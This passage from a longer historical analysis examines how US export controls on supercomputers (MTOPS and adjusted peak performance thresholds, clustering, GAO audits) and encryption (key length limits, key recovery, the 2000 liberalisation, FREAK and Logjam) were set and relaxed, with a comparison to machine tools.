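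GAO also looked for foreign suppliers and found few. Three Japanese companies competed worldwide. Two of them competed mainly at the very top of the market and reported no sales to tier 3 countries. One German company had made a few such sales. Japan and Germany both had controls much like the American ones. American officials believed the machines China had built rated about 2,500 MTOPS, although China had announced one of 13,000. India's best rated about 2,000, and an Energy Department official said Russia had never built anything faster than that. Under the legal test of foreign availability, computers above 2,000 MTOPS did not qualify for decontrol.

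The Commerce Department replied that this test was a Cold War concept and that "worldwide" availability was what mattered. The two standards lead to different policies. American officials had no way to stop the Chinese and Taiwanese factories that made five-axis mills. The computer supply that was hard to control was mostly American, consisting of machines that dealers resold and processors that buyers could fit into their own machines. Officials had authority over those sales but doubted that they could use it at an acceptable cost. That is a weaker claim than having no control, and it depends on evidence about cost that nobody had gathered.

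GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that officials had based the new civilian limit of 12,300 MTOPS on a forecast for an eight-processor computer using an Intel chip due in mid-2000. Intel expected that computer to rate 12,251. The White House justified the increase by calling such computers "widely available" and therefore "uncontrollable", but no law or regulation defined either term. The Defense Department wrote that manufacturers would produce millions of four- and eight-processor machines, but an industry study it had used predicted 2000 sales of about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor ones. Three of the largest sellers also told GAO that customers could not add a processor to an eight-processor machine without going back to the company.

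The White House report of 1999 effectively dropped the first premise. It stated that the armed forces used computers of every speed in virtually all their work, so no speed threshold could separate military computers from harmless ones. If that is right, the threshold can depend only on which computers are controllable, and it has to rise as faster ones become widely available.

According to GAO, Defense officials admitted that they had based the 190,000 MTOPS threshold on the market and the government's view of what it could control, not on the military uses of the machines. In December 2001 the White House told Congress that servers with close to 190,000 MTOPS, built with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, would be widely available early in 2002, and it named ten companies as suppliers. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May 2002 only Unisys was making such a server. Several of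 the others had no plans to, because there was little software for so powerful a machine and only a small market. A market research firm had no record of anyone shipping one in the first quarter of 2002.

The forecast had come from the industry. Defense officials said company representatives had told them the market would be "flooded" with these servers. A lobby group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had requested the higher limit, and one of its two chairmen was the director of government affairs at Unisys. Commerce officials did not check the forecast with a foreign availability study. They said at one point that industry had made its case informally, and at another that the department lacked the resources for one.

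The control cost American companies very little at that level. In 2001 exporters submitted 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the Commerce Department approved 15, including six for China. Japan sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year. The military stakes were larger, since computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's needs.

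GAO showed that the government had justified the increase badly, but not that the new limit would be wrong for long. The Commerce Department conceded only that the market had developed more slowly than expected, and some of the ten companies planned to sell 32-processor machines in 2003 or later. Still, a limit set a year or two ahead of the market makes buying easier for a rival's weapons laboratory during that time, and none of the officials involved had tried to estimate how much that mattered.

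The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement kept their limit at 28,000 MTOPS, and some complained that the United States had acted alone. The Commerce Department replied that the formal American limit was still 28,000 and that it had only widened a licence exception. GAO countered that this had the same practical effect as raising the limit. Most of the other members nonetheless favoured removing computers from the list altogether, and the European Union had proposed abolishing the MTOPS limit in 2001. American officials refused, partly because Congress had written MTOPS into law.

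### Linking cheap computers together

After seeing a draft of the 2002 audit, the State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but stood by the conclusion, because a buyer could get round any limit by clustering. A cluster is a group of ordinary networked computers that work on parts of the same problem at once. Each computer falls below the limit, so it needs no licence, and the buyer connects them after delivery.

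Clusters work well on problems that divide into separate pieces. In other problems, such as simulating a shock wave crossing an object, every piece depends on its neighbours, so the computers have to exchange results constantly and spend much of their time waiting for the network. Clusters also took skill to run. Experts told GAO that a home-built cluster could be harder to operate than to build, because it lacked the software that a supercomputer's maker supplies and operators had to do much of the work by hand.

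The State Department argued that clusters could do the same work as controlled machines "in the vast majority of applications". It said that nuclear and other weapons design did not need answers in real time, so a somewhat slower machine would do. It also pointed out that the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore were themselves moving to clusters, and that some of the countries subject to the controls might be among the best at building them. By contrast, the Defense Department had concluded in October 2001 that clusters did not match the overall performance of the machines American companies sold, and that other countries' use of them did not justify decontrolling every class of high-performance computer.

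Defense officials also disagreed among themselves. Two offices, one for science and one for technology security, believed that a country of concern could build a cluster faster than 190,000 MTOPS from parts on the open market, and that this made all the controls ineffective. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration believed that such countries still faced significant obstacles.

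The two departments were partly answering different questions. The State Department asked whether a determined weapons laboratory could get its work done, and the Defense Department asked whether a cluster was as good as a finished supercomputer. Both could be right if a control's purpose is to make a rival's work slower and more expensive. GAO took roughly that view. In 2000 it had called the controls ineffective because they could not stop clustering, and the Commerce Department cited that finding against it two years later. GAO replied that clusters were still slower and more trouble to use, and that raising the limit to 190,000 let their owners avoid these drawbacks by buying the finished machine.

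Later evidence supported the State Department's view of what a cluster could achieve. By 2006, Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) cited them in its rule that year as proof of foreign availability.

Buyers could also import a single small machine and enlarge it later. Many supercomputers of the 1990s held dozens or hundreds of standard processors on removable boards, and owners could add more boards after export. GAO asked the government for cases of countries secretly enlarging American machines this way and received none. Goodman and colleagues said in 1998 that rating each computer at the largest size it could reach would remove the worry about later upgrades.

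### Enforcement and the notification law

Under the 1996 rules, an American company could ship a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a civilian buyer in China or Russia without a licence, but it had to decide for itself whether the buyer was civilian. Some industry and government officials told GAO that companies lacked the information to do this, especially in China, where many state-owned firms had close ties to the army.

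The United States had refused several times to approve computers for Russian nuclear work. Russia then obtained IBM machines without a licence and installed them at Arzamas-16 (now Sarov), the closed city where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. GAO counts 17 machines, and McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. American officials first demanded the computers back, but after two years of negotiation they settled for Russia moving them to a new commercial computing centre in the same city, which opened in October 1999.

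In the second case, a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems reportedly sold a computer without a licence in 1997 to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a Chinese army weapons research centre. The computer went back to the United States that November.

In the same month Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which reduced the discretion that the 1996 rules had given companies. An exporter now had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to any tier 3 country. The Commerce, Defense, State and Energy Departments had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The Commerce Department also had to check every such computer after delivery. The president could raise the notification level only by giving Congress a written justification and then waiting six months, a delay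 that Congress later cut to 60 days. The justification had to cover foreign availability, the military uses of the computers that would no longer require notification, and the effect of those uses on American security. GAO later audited the White House reports against these three requirements.

McLoughlin and Fergusson are wrong to present the law as partly a response to the Cox Committee, because the president signed it in November 1997 and the House did not set up the committee until 1998. GAO attributes the law to worries that American computers were reaching countries of proliferation concern, which fits the Russian and Chinese cases. The committee, led by Representative Christopher Cox, investigated the transfer of technology to China, and its May 1999 report strengthened the case for such controls. It found that Chinese buyers were linking slower machines into clusters and that China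 had resisted inspections.

The notification system let nearly everything through. According to GAO, the United States approved the export of 4,092 high-performance computers to tier 3 countries from November 1997 to August 1999. Only 141 of them needed a licence because of a possible military or weapons connection, including 79 of the 113 for India and 48 of the 1,924 for China. Chinese buyers may have been much more likely to be civilian. One would also expect this gap if American officials could identify India's weapons laboratories but could not tell who was behind a Chinese company.

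Checks after delivery were supposed to catch mistakes. China allowed none until June 1998, and afterwards the Chinese government decided when they took place. By January 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 checks in China, some of them on machines that were by then too slow to need a licence. Britain, France and Germany kept American inspectors out, but they did the checks themselves and reported the results.

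Even a completed check could confirm that a computer was in the right building but revealed little about its use. Energy Department scientists told GAO that it was easy to conceal what a computer was doing, and the inspectors had no training in computers. Determining a computer's use would have required examining its internal data, which was expensive and intrusive. A licence could require the buyer to keep logs or accept remote monitoring, but Commerce officials said they no longer read logs and did not monitor remotely.

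### How MTOPS worked, and why it misled

The formula behind MTOPS, composite theoretical performance (CTP), dates from 1991. The 2006 rule includes the full formula, which takes three steps to calculate.

First, the engineer finds the maximum number of operations per second that each arithmetic unit in the computer can perform. A unit that can begin a new operation on every tick of the processor's clock gets credit for one operation per tick, or more if it handles several numbers at once. A processor that can add and multiply in the same tick counts as two units.

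The second step adjusts for the length of the numbers. Computers store numbers in strings of bits, and longer strings give more precise results. The engineer multiplies each unit's rate by

L = 1/3 + (number of bits)/96

so 64-bit arithmetic counts in full, 32-bit arithmetic counts for two-thirds and 16-bit arithmetic for half.

The third step combines the units. If they share one memory, the fastest counts in full and each of the others counts at 75 per cent. If they do not share memory, the weight of the additional units drops in stages, to 30 per cent beyond the 256th unit, and falls further if the connections between the units are very slow.

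One of the machines in the 1999 audit, a server with eight Intel Pentium III Xeon processors running at 550 million ticks a second, shows the formula at work. These processors could do two 32-bit additions and two 32-bit multiplications per tick. Each therefore had two units, and each unit rated

550 × 2 × 2/3 = 733.3 MTOPS

The server had 16 such units, so its total was

733.3 × (1 + 15 × 0.75) = 8,983 MTOPS

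which is the figure the manufacturer gave GAO. In October 1999 it put the machine above the 7,000 limit for civilian buyers that had applied until that July, and below the new one.

Nearly all of that rating came from 32-bit arithmetic, which chipmakers had added to cheap processors to speed up graphics and sound. Scientific simulation usually needs 64 bits. BIS estimated that counting the 32-bit operations overstated a cheap processor's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. Including them also made MTOPS harder to calculate. The calculation sometimes required a manufacturer's confidential design data, and experts could still disagree about the result.

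The formula's second fault, which mattered more for security, was that it undervalued vector supercomputers, the expensive machines that Cray and a few others built. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and on many scientific problems it keeps working close to its top speed, while an ordinary processor spends more of its time waiting for data. MTOPS measures only the theoretical peak, so it could give a group of cheap processors the same rating as a vector machine that was much faster at the work weapons designers do.

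By 2001 GAO, a Defense Department advisory board and CSIS had all called for an end to MTOPS. CSIS argued that no measure of a single machine could still work. But Congress had required MTOPS by law, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing those provisions.

### Adjusted peak performance

The United States and Japan proposed a replacement to Wassenaar's members in 2005, and they accepted it unanimously that December. BIS adopted it in April 2006. The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. The engineer finds each processor's peak rate R and adds the rates together with weights W:

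APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The weighting factor W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. BIS chose 0.3 as a rough average of how ordinary machines performed relative to vector machines on a range of real problems. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted floating-point operations a second. The new limit was 0.75 WT.

If each processor in the Xeon server produced one 64-bit result per tick, its rating under the new formula was

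8 × 550 million × 0.3 = 1.32 billion operations a second, or 0.00132 WT

The machine's performance was about 1/21 of the last MTOPS limit and less than 1/500 of the 2006 limit. Much of that difference arises because the 2006 measure ignores 32-bit arithmetic and gives ordinary processors a low weight.

At the top of the market, the weights have the opposite effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) rates a processor in the Cray X1E, a vector machine, at about 0.0163 WT, so a system needs a licence once it has 47 of them. The Cray XT3, which used ordinary AMD Opteron processors, needed 481 to reach the same threshold.

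BIS settled the argument over clusters by leaving most of them out of the calculation. Under the guide, engineers add processors together only if they share memory or are connected by a manufacturer's own specialised network, as in the XT3. A cluster connected by Ethernet or another standard network takes the rating of its fastest single computer. The guide's example is a cluster of four-processor Opteron servers, which rates 0.00624 WT however many servers the owner adds. With 1,000 servers, it would have about as many processors as a large XT3 and the same peak speed, but the XT3 rates 6.4 WT, more than eight times the limit, while the cluster remains far below it. BIS had treated clusters on standard networks the same way under MTOPS.

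This amounts to a compromise between the State and Defense Departments. The government stopped trying to control clusters of ordinary parts but kept its controls on the vector machines and proprietary systems that the Defense Department thought clusters could not match. Very few exports were left under control. BIS expected licence applications for high-performance computers to fall by about 90 per cent, or six applications, over the following six months.

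A processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers rates zero under APP, whatever its speed. That was reasonable while the concern was nuclear simulation. AI models run mostly on shorter numbers, so BIS later needed a different measure for AI chips, total processing performance, which again counts operations on shorter numbers.

The new limit became outdated as quickly as the old ones. AMD (2026) publishes the APP rating of each of its server processors so that customers can follow the export rules. The fastest chip in its first EPYC series is rated at 0.2458 WT, about a third of the 2006 limit. Two series later, the fastest is rated at 1.129 WT. The best current model, the EPYC 9965, is rated at 5.391 WT, about seven times the limit that BIS set in 2006 for the most sensitive supercomputers. Even some models in the small EPYC 4005 series exceed 1.3 WT. Regulators raised the limit repeatedly after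 2006 because otherwise a Chinese company would have needed an American licence to buy an ordinary office server.

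## Encryption: from munition to ordinary software

Encryption keeps messages secret. By the 1990s many customers got it as software, which a company could send abroad on a disk or over a telephone line, so it was harder for customs officers to find than a five-axis mill or a supercomputer. American officials nevertheless controlled it more strictly than either of those goods. Until 1996 they classed nearly all strong encryption as a munition, but from January 2000 they let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers almost anywhere.

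### How long it takes to guess a key

Encryption scrambles a message by combining it with a secret number called a key, and only someone with the right key can unscramble it. Computers store keys as strings of bits, each a 0 or a 1, so a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If the scrambling method has no flaws, an eavesdropper has to try keys until one works, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

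In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a key-guessing machine for less than $250,000. According to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*, it tried 92 billion keys a second and broke a message with a 56-bit key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. There are 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, keys of that length, so trying them all would have taken about nine days. The table applies the same speed to other key lengths.

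| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.4 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

A machine a trillion times faster would still need more than 100 million years for the 128-bit keys.

These figures apply when both sides share one secret key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published another method, public-key cryptography, in 1976. It lets two people who have never met agree on a secret over a line that others can tap. Its keys are large numbers with a mathematical structure that attackers can exploit, so they must be much longer to give the same protection. Export rules set a separate limit for these keys, usually 512 bits.

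### A munition with civilian customers

For decades after the Second World War, nearly all buyers of serious encryption equipment were governments, and American officials put all of it on the State Department's Munitions List. According to Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, a munitions licence covered one product and one named customer. (Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser rules.) Approval took weeks or months, and makers who sold through dealers often did not know who the final customer was. The law on munitions also took no account of whether comparable products were available abroad.

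The government itself helped create a civilian market for encryption. In 1977 it adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), based on an IBM design, for its unclassified data. The standard had a 56-bit key, down from 128 bits in IBM's original version. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), banks came to rely heavily on DES, and by 1986 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had certified more than 400 products that used it.

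NSA staff had less success controlling research. In the late 1970s an NSA employee warned a professional society that a talk by Stanford researchers on public-key cryptography might break export law, but the talk went ahead. From 1980 academics could choose to send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency asked for few changes.

Export control was the stronger tool, and it also affected Americans at home. Diffie and Landau point out that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and that making two versions of a product cost more than making one. Many companies therefore sold the weaker, exportable version to everyone. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus did make separate foreign versions, with weak encryption or none, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from New America, a think tank that campaigns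 for strong encryption.

Officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption by key length. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, that products using either of two RSA algorithms with keys of no more than 40 bits would get quick export approval. At the time a personal computer could break a 40-bit message in a month or so, so these products gave poor protection to a company's plans or personnel records. The limit did not entirely suit the NSA either, because its interception equipment had to sort messages in a fraction of a second. If even a few per cent of the world's traffic had used weak encryption, the agency could no longer have picked out the messages worth recording.

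Key length was a bad measure of military use because a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer protects a top-secret message equally well. In 1996 seven cryptographers hired by the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, advised companies to use keys of at least 75 bits, and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years (IEEE, *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security*, 1996).

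### The offer of key recovery

American officials also looked for a way to allow strong encryption and still read the messages. Under key recovery, which they first called key escrow, someone other than the user holds a copy of the key and must give it to officials who have legal authority to ask. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key while the government held a copy of each key. The government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994, although nearly all the written comments opposed it. A few months later the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw that could keep officials from reading the messages. Few companies bought the chip.

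The Clinton administration then tried to get key recovery in exchange for looser export rules. On 15 November 1996 Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which transferred all encryption except military designs from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), set the terms. Companies could export products with key recovery at any key length after a single review. Until 1 January 1999 they could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they submitted a business plan for developing products that had it.

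The new list changed less than its name suggests. Some of the State Department's licensing staff moved to the Commerce Department to do the same work. Clinton also declared that encryption exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that the facts about foreign supply were too secret to argue in public or review in court. He therefore exempted encryption from the foreign availability rules, the usual way to get a product removed from the list. That summer, a National Research Council panel with access to classified material had concluded that people could debate encryption policy reasonably without secret information.

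The exchange failed within two years. Opponents worried that whoever held the keys might misuse them or have them stolen. In 1997 a group that included Blaze and Diffie concluded that key recovery on the scale the police wanted would make everyone's systems less secure and much more expensive. American diplomats also failed to persuade other countries. Kehl and colleagues read the 1997 guidelines of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, as a rejection of key recovery, while American officials stressed that the guidelines left room for it. The European Commission more clearly rejected the American proposals, which it saw as a threat to privacy and growth and unlikely to work.

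In September 1998 the administration stopped requiring business plans from companies that exported 56-bit products. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken a 56-bit key two months earlier, and by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

### From key length to customer

In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement revised their common list of export controls. The list had in principle covered encryption of every strength, but it exempted mass-market software with keys of any length. The members now freed all products with keys of up to 56 bits, which loosened the controls on specialised products. They also extended the mass-market exemption to hardware but limited it to keys of up to 64 bits, which tightened the controls on popular software.

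Diffie and Landau call this a coup for the Clinton administration, which expected other governments to start restricting software they had let through. But members could set their own policies, which ranged from no controls in Denmark to fairly strict ones in France. In 1999 a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an interception network run by the United States, Britain and their English-speaking allies that monitored commercial satellite links. Many Europeans concluded that its purpose was to spy on their companies. This gave European governments their own reason to want strong encryption, and in June 2000 the European Union announced it was ending export controls on encryption among its members and close partners.

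The United States had already relented on export controls. Vice President Al Gore announced the new policy on 16 September 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect on 14 January 2000. Key length almost stopped mattering, because companies could export products of any strength to any non-government customer once officials had reviewed them. They could ship a product if they heard nothing within 30 days of submitting it for review.

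Foreign governments could buy only "retail" products without a licence. Officials decided what counted as retail based on sales volume, how the maker distributed the product, whether buyers could modify it and how much support they needed. Help-desk calls did not count as substantial support.

A publisher of free source code, the human-readable text of a program, only had to email the web address to the bureau. Posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a banned country.

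The new rule about customers matched the NSA's interests much better than the old limit on key length. Diffie and Landau note that national communications networks are the main target of American interception, and that officials kept products for protecting such networks out of the retail category. Unlike the key-length limit, the new rule tried to distinguish a bank from an army, though it was harder to apply to a partly state-owned telephone company.

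### How much could foreigners supply?

Three months before Gore's announcement, a team at George Washington University published *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a count of the encryption products available outside the United States. The team updated a survey that a security company had kept since 1993. They posted requests for information on newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and found most of the new products by searching the web.

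The survey found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong algorithms with keys longer than the 56 bits of DES. In all, 512 foreign companies made or distributed encryption products. Britain led with 139 products, and Germany had 104. Japan's total had risen from 6 to 18 in a year and a half.

Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, sponsored the survey, and two of the survey's five authors worked for a company that sold security software. The survey also counted products rather than sales, so an obscure program from Estonia counted the same as a market leader. It still showed that strong encryption was not an American monopoly. One of its examples was Brokat, a German firm that had offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. A committee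 that advised the president on encryption exports reported in 1998 that Brokat held half the European market for Internet banking software, although encryption brought in 10 per cent or less of its revenue.

Officials had seen much of this evidence but interpreted it differently. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*, a 1999 chapter of its annual report on export controls, cited the earlier version of the same survey, which listed 656 foreign products and 963 American ones. The bureau argued that American companies dominated the market and made better encryption, whereas Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average. The bureau also conceded that customers rarely checked quality before buying and went by price, features and advertised strength. That weakens its case, because a foreign product advertised with a longer key could win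 the sale even if it was worse.

After the 2000 rules, the Bureau of Export Administration defended the remaining controls in its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). It accepted that more countries could now make sophisticated encryption, but said that most of them shared American security concerns and that a "core group" of companies supplied much of the world. The university survey partly supports this, since eight countries, all on good terms with the United States, made nearly three-quarters of the foreign products.

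Friendly suppliers help only if they enforce similar controls, and in 1999 several did not. The argument also applies poorly to software, because one uncontrolled source can supply everyone with copies, while no single chip factory can supply everyone with chips.

### Why the government gave way

Diffie and Landau put the Internet first among the causes. People on a telephone can recognise each other's voices, but computers that communicate unattended need cryptography to be secure, and online trade depends on it. Officials relaxed the controls one industry at a time. In May 1997 they allowed home-banking software with keys of any length. In 1998 they did the same for banks in 45 countries, and then for health care and online shops. The president's advisory committee warned in August 1999 that mass-market products were hard to control once even a few sectors were allowed to have them.

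Open publication made the controls hard to enforce. In the early 1990s Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the rules allowed. Someone put it on American websites, and it soon reached foreign users. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years, then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and no official tried to stop it. In 1994 the State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could freely export a textbook containing source code but not a disk with the same code.

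Diffie and Landau see the open-source movement, whose programmers share their code freely, as a separate cause. Officials had designed the controls for packaged products from a company they could hold responsible, but volunteers in many countries were now writing software together. If an American operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it themselves. The bureau admitted in 2001 that open-source encryption was harder to control than proprietary products.

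Court rulings also cast doubt on the export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In June 1995, after he sued, the State Department told him that it restricted the source code but not his academic paper about it, according to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that later heard the case. In August 1997 a district judge ruled that the export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. She suspended her order while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In May 1999 the appeals court upheld her ruling by two votes to one, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas.

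On 30 September, two weeks after Gore's announcement, the court withdrew that ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then argued that the new rules had made the case moot, and the court agreed. Karn had already lost a similar suit. Diffie and Landau nevertheless count the free-speech problem among the causes, because officials feared that the Supreme Court might strike down the controls on source code altogether.

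Industry lobbying probably determined when the government relaxed the controls. Software companies and privacy groups backed the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have removed most of the export limits. An Economic Strategy Institute estimate that circulated in the campaign put the cost of the controls at $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, a range too wide to be strong evidence. The bill gained 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority but fewer than the 290 needed to override a veto. In 1999 it passed all five committees that had to consider it and was heading for a vote when Gore announced rules with much the same effect.

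By changing the rules themselves, officials kept the power to change them again, which a new law would have taken away. Gore was also running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley. Kehl and colleagues give the lobbying campaign much of the credit. Diffie and Landau describe the same events but don't list lobbying among the underlying causes. The two accounts are compatible if the spread of encryption had already made the old policy hard to defend and Congress made dropping it urgent.

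The National Research Council's main report on encryption, requested by Congress, came out in the summer of 1996. The council appointed 16 experts, many of them former officials and 13 with security clearances. Opponents of the controls expected the panel to side with the government. Instead it found that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and advised officials to make 56-bit products easy to export and to relax the other controls gradually. Gore called the changes of October 1996 "broadly consistent" with this advice, though the panel had not made key recovery a condition. Diffie and Landau saw no immediate effect on policy. The report probably mattered more as support for critics' arguments over the next three years, because the panel was hard to dismiss as naive about security.

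According to Diffie and Landau, two other pressures came from inside the government. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, and companies would not build good security into it if they could not export it. The administration had also defended its policy in public by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, which shifted its proposals towards the needs of the police. Court orders against individual suspects were of little use to agencies that monitored foreign traffic in bulk, so those agencies became less eager to fight for the controls.

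### What stayed controlled

After 2000 most strong encryption stayed on the Commerce Control List, and exporters sold it under a licence exception. The government took the same approach to supercomputers two years later. Companies still had to submit most encryption products for a technical review and report sales of some of them afterwards.

In October 2000 the bureau responded to the European decision by ending the 30-day wait for sales to the European Union and eight other countries, among them Japan and Australia. Even for sales to those countries, it required licences for "cryptanalytic items", specialised tools for breaking codes. Exporters still needed licences to sell non-retail products, such as high-end network equipment, to governments elsewhere. Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria remained under embargo, and encryption designed for military use stayed on the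 Munitions List.

Licence applications fell from 1,753 in fiscal 1998 to 341 in fiscal 2001, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption* (2002) and its 1999 report. Officials denied only 13 of the 1998 applications, but companies could avoid applying by shipping a weaker version, so the denials understate the burden. In fiscal 2001 the bureau reviewed 1,405 strong products and classed nearly 80 per cent of them as retail.

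A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea. The reviews and reports continued, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) revised them a decade after the 2000 rules.

### What export-grade keys cost later

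In the 1990s programmers complied with American export limits by adding "export" encryption options, with public keys of no more than 512 bits, to the software that protects web pages. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on an encryption method that both support. After 2000 nobody needed the export options, but many servers still supported them. In 2015 researchers found two ways to force modern browsers to use them.

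The FREAK attack targets RSA, a public-key method in which the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a wireless router, intercepts the browser's request for normal encryption and asks the server for the export version instead. The server replies with a 512-bit key, which the browser should reject, but a bug in several widely used programs led browsers on Android and Apple devices, among others, to accept it. Researchers factored such keys within hours on rented computers. Many servers reused the same key for days, so an attacker could break it once and then read or alter other connections. Scans found that more than a quarter of secure web servers still supported export keys.

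The second attack, Logjam, works even on browsers without such a bug because it exploits a flaw in the design of the security protocol itself (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, 2019). It targets Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which both computers know a prime number p and a base g. One picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. The other picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Both can then compute the shared secret, gᵃᵇ mod p, but an eavesdropper has to work out a or b from the numbers sent, which is very hard when p is long enough.

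In the export version, p had only 512 bits. The server signs the numbers it sends but not its choice of method, so an attacker can pass off the export version as the normal one.

Most of the computation needed to break the exchange depends only on the prime p, and 92 per cent of the popular sites that supported the export version used one of two primes. Adrian and colleagues spent a week on each prime, using idle time on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores for much of the work. They could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Among the million most popular domains, 8.4 per cent of secure sites were vulnerable.

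The scans measured how many sites were exposed, not how many people lost data, and browser makers changed their software after the discoveries. Bugs and design flaws contributed to both attacks, along with the export rules. But neither attack would have worked in this form without the short keys that American officials had required for foreigners, which were still available on servers that Americans also used. Adrian and colleagues write that the government had chosen a key length that only the NSA was supposed to be able to break.

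## Why the three earlier controls were relaxed

The American government dropped most of its limits on encryption within four years of taking it off the Munitions List. Five-axis machine tools still needed a licence in 2009, more than thirty years after the first ones went on sale. The table compares the three cases on factors that might explain the difference.

| | Machine tools | Supercomputers | Encryption |
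|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled parameter | Axes that move together; positioning accuracy | Theoretical speed, in MTOPS until 2006 | Key length until 2000, then mainly the type of customer |
| Suppliers | Firms in a dozen or so countries, including 20 in China by 2009 | A few American and Japanese makers | More than 500 foreign firms by 1999, besides the American ones |
| Copying or substitution | China could make ordinary models, but perhaps not the most accurate | Hard to copy, but clusters of ordinary computers did much of the same work | Anyone could copy software at almost no cost |
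| Allied agreement | A shared list, which some allies applied faster | A pact with Japan from 1984; by 2002 a far higher limit than other Wassenaar members' | Weak: most allies rejected key recovery |
| Civilian market | Many industries, but few machines | Small at the top, huge for the ordinary computers that caught up with the limit | Potentially everyone online |
| Who pushed for change | Toolmakers, and European allies in 1990 | Computer makers and the Commerce Department | Software companies, privacy groups and much of Congress |
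| What stayed controlled | Five-axis mills and grinders, and the most accurate machines | Vector machines and other specialised systems | Code-breaking tools, military designs and some sales to foreign governments |

### Four causes of relaxation

Foreign availability is clearest for machine tools. *Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critical study of export controls by the journalist Robert Kuttner for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that the Soviet Union imported more than $1 billion worth of machine tools in 1988. West German firms supplied $568 million of that and Japanese firms $122 million, while American firms sold $1.3 million. At American trade fairs, Soviet makers even showed machines that American companies could not legally have sold to them.

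Yet officials relaxed the machine tool rules least. Foreign supply doesn't neatly explain the other two cases either. GAO found few foreign makers of fast computers in 1998, but presidents kept raising the limit. Clinton exempted encryption from the foreign availability rules. The main relaxation did not come through the formal procedure for proving foreign availability in any of the three cases. Foreign suppliers mattered mostly because American firms that lost sales to them complained to Congress and the Commerce Department.

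The size of the civilian market explains how far each of the three controls was relaxed better than the number of foreign suppliers does. Kuttner remarked that his thirteen-year-old daughter wrote her book reports on a computer that the government would have kept secret in 1970. Once ordinary computers reached the control threshold, officials had to either raise it or require licences for office equipment. Encryption controls were also relaxed when banks and online shops needed encryption. Machine tools never had a mass civilian market. American firms sold few five-axis mills abroad, so a licence requirement annoyed few people outside the industry.

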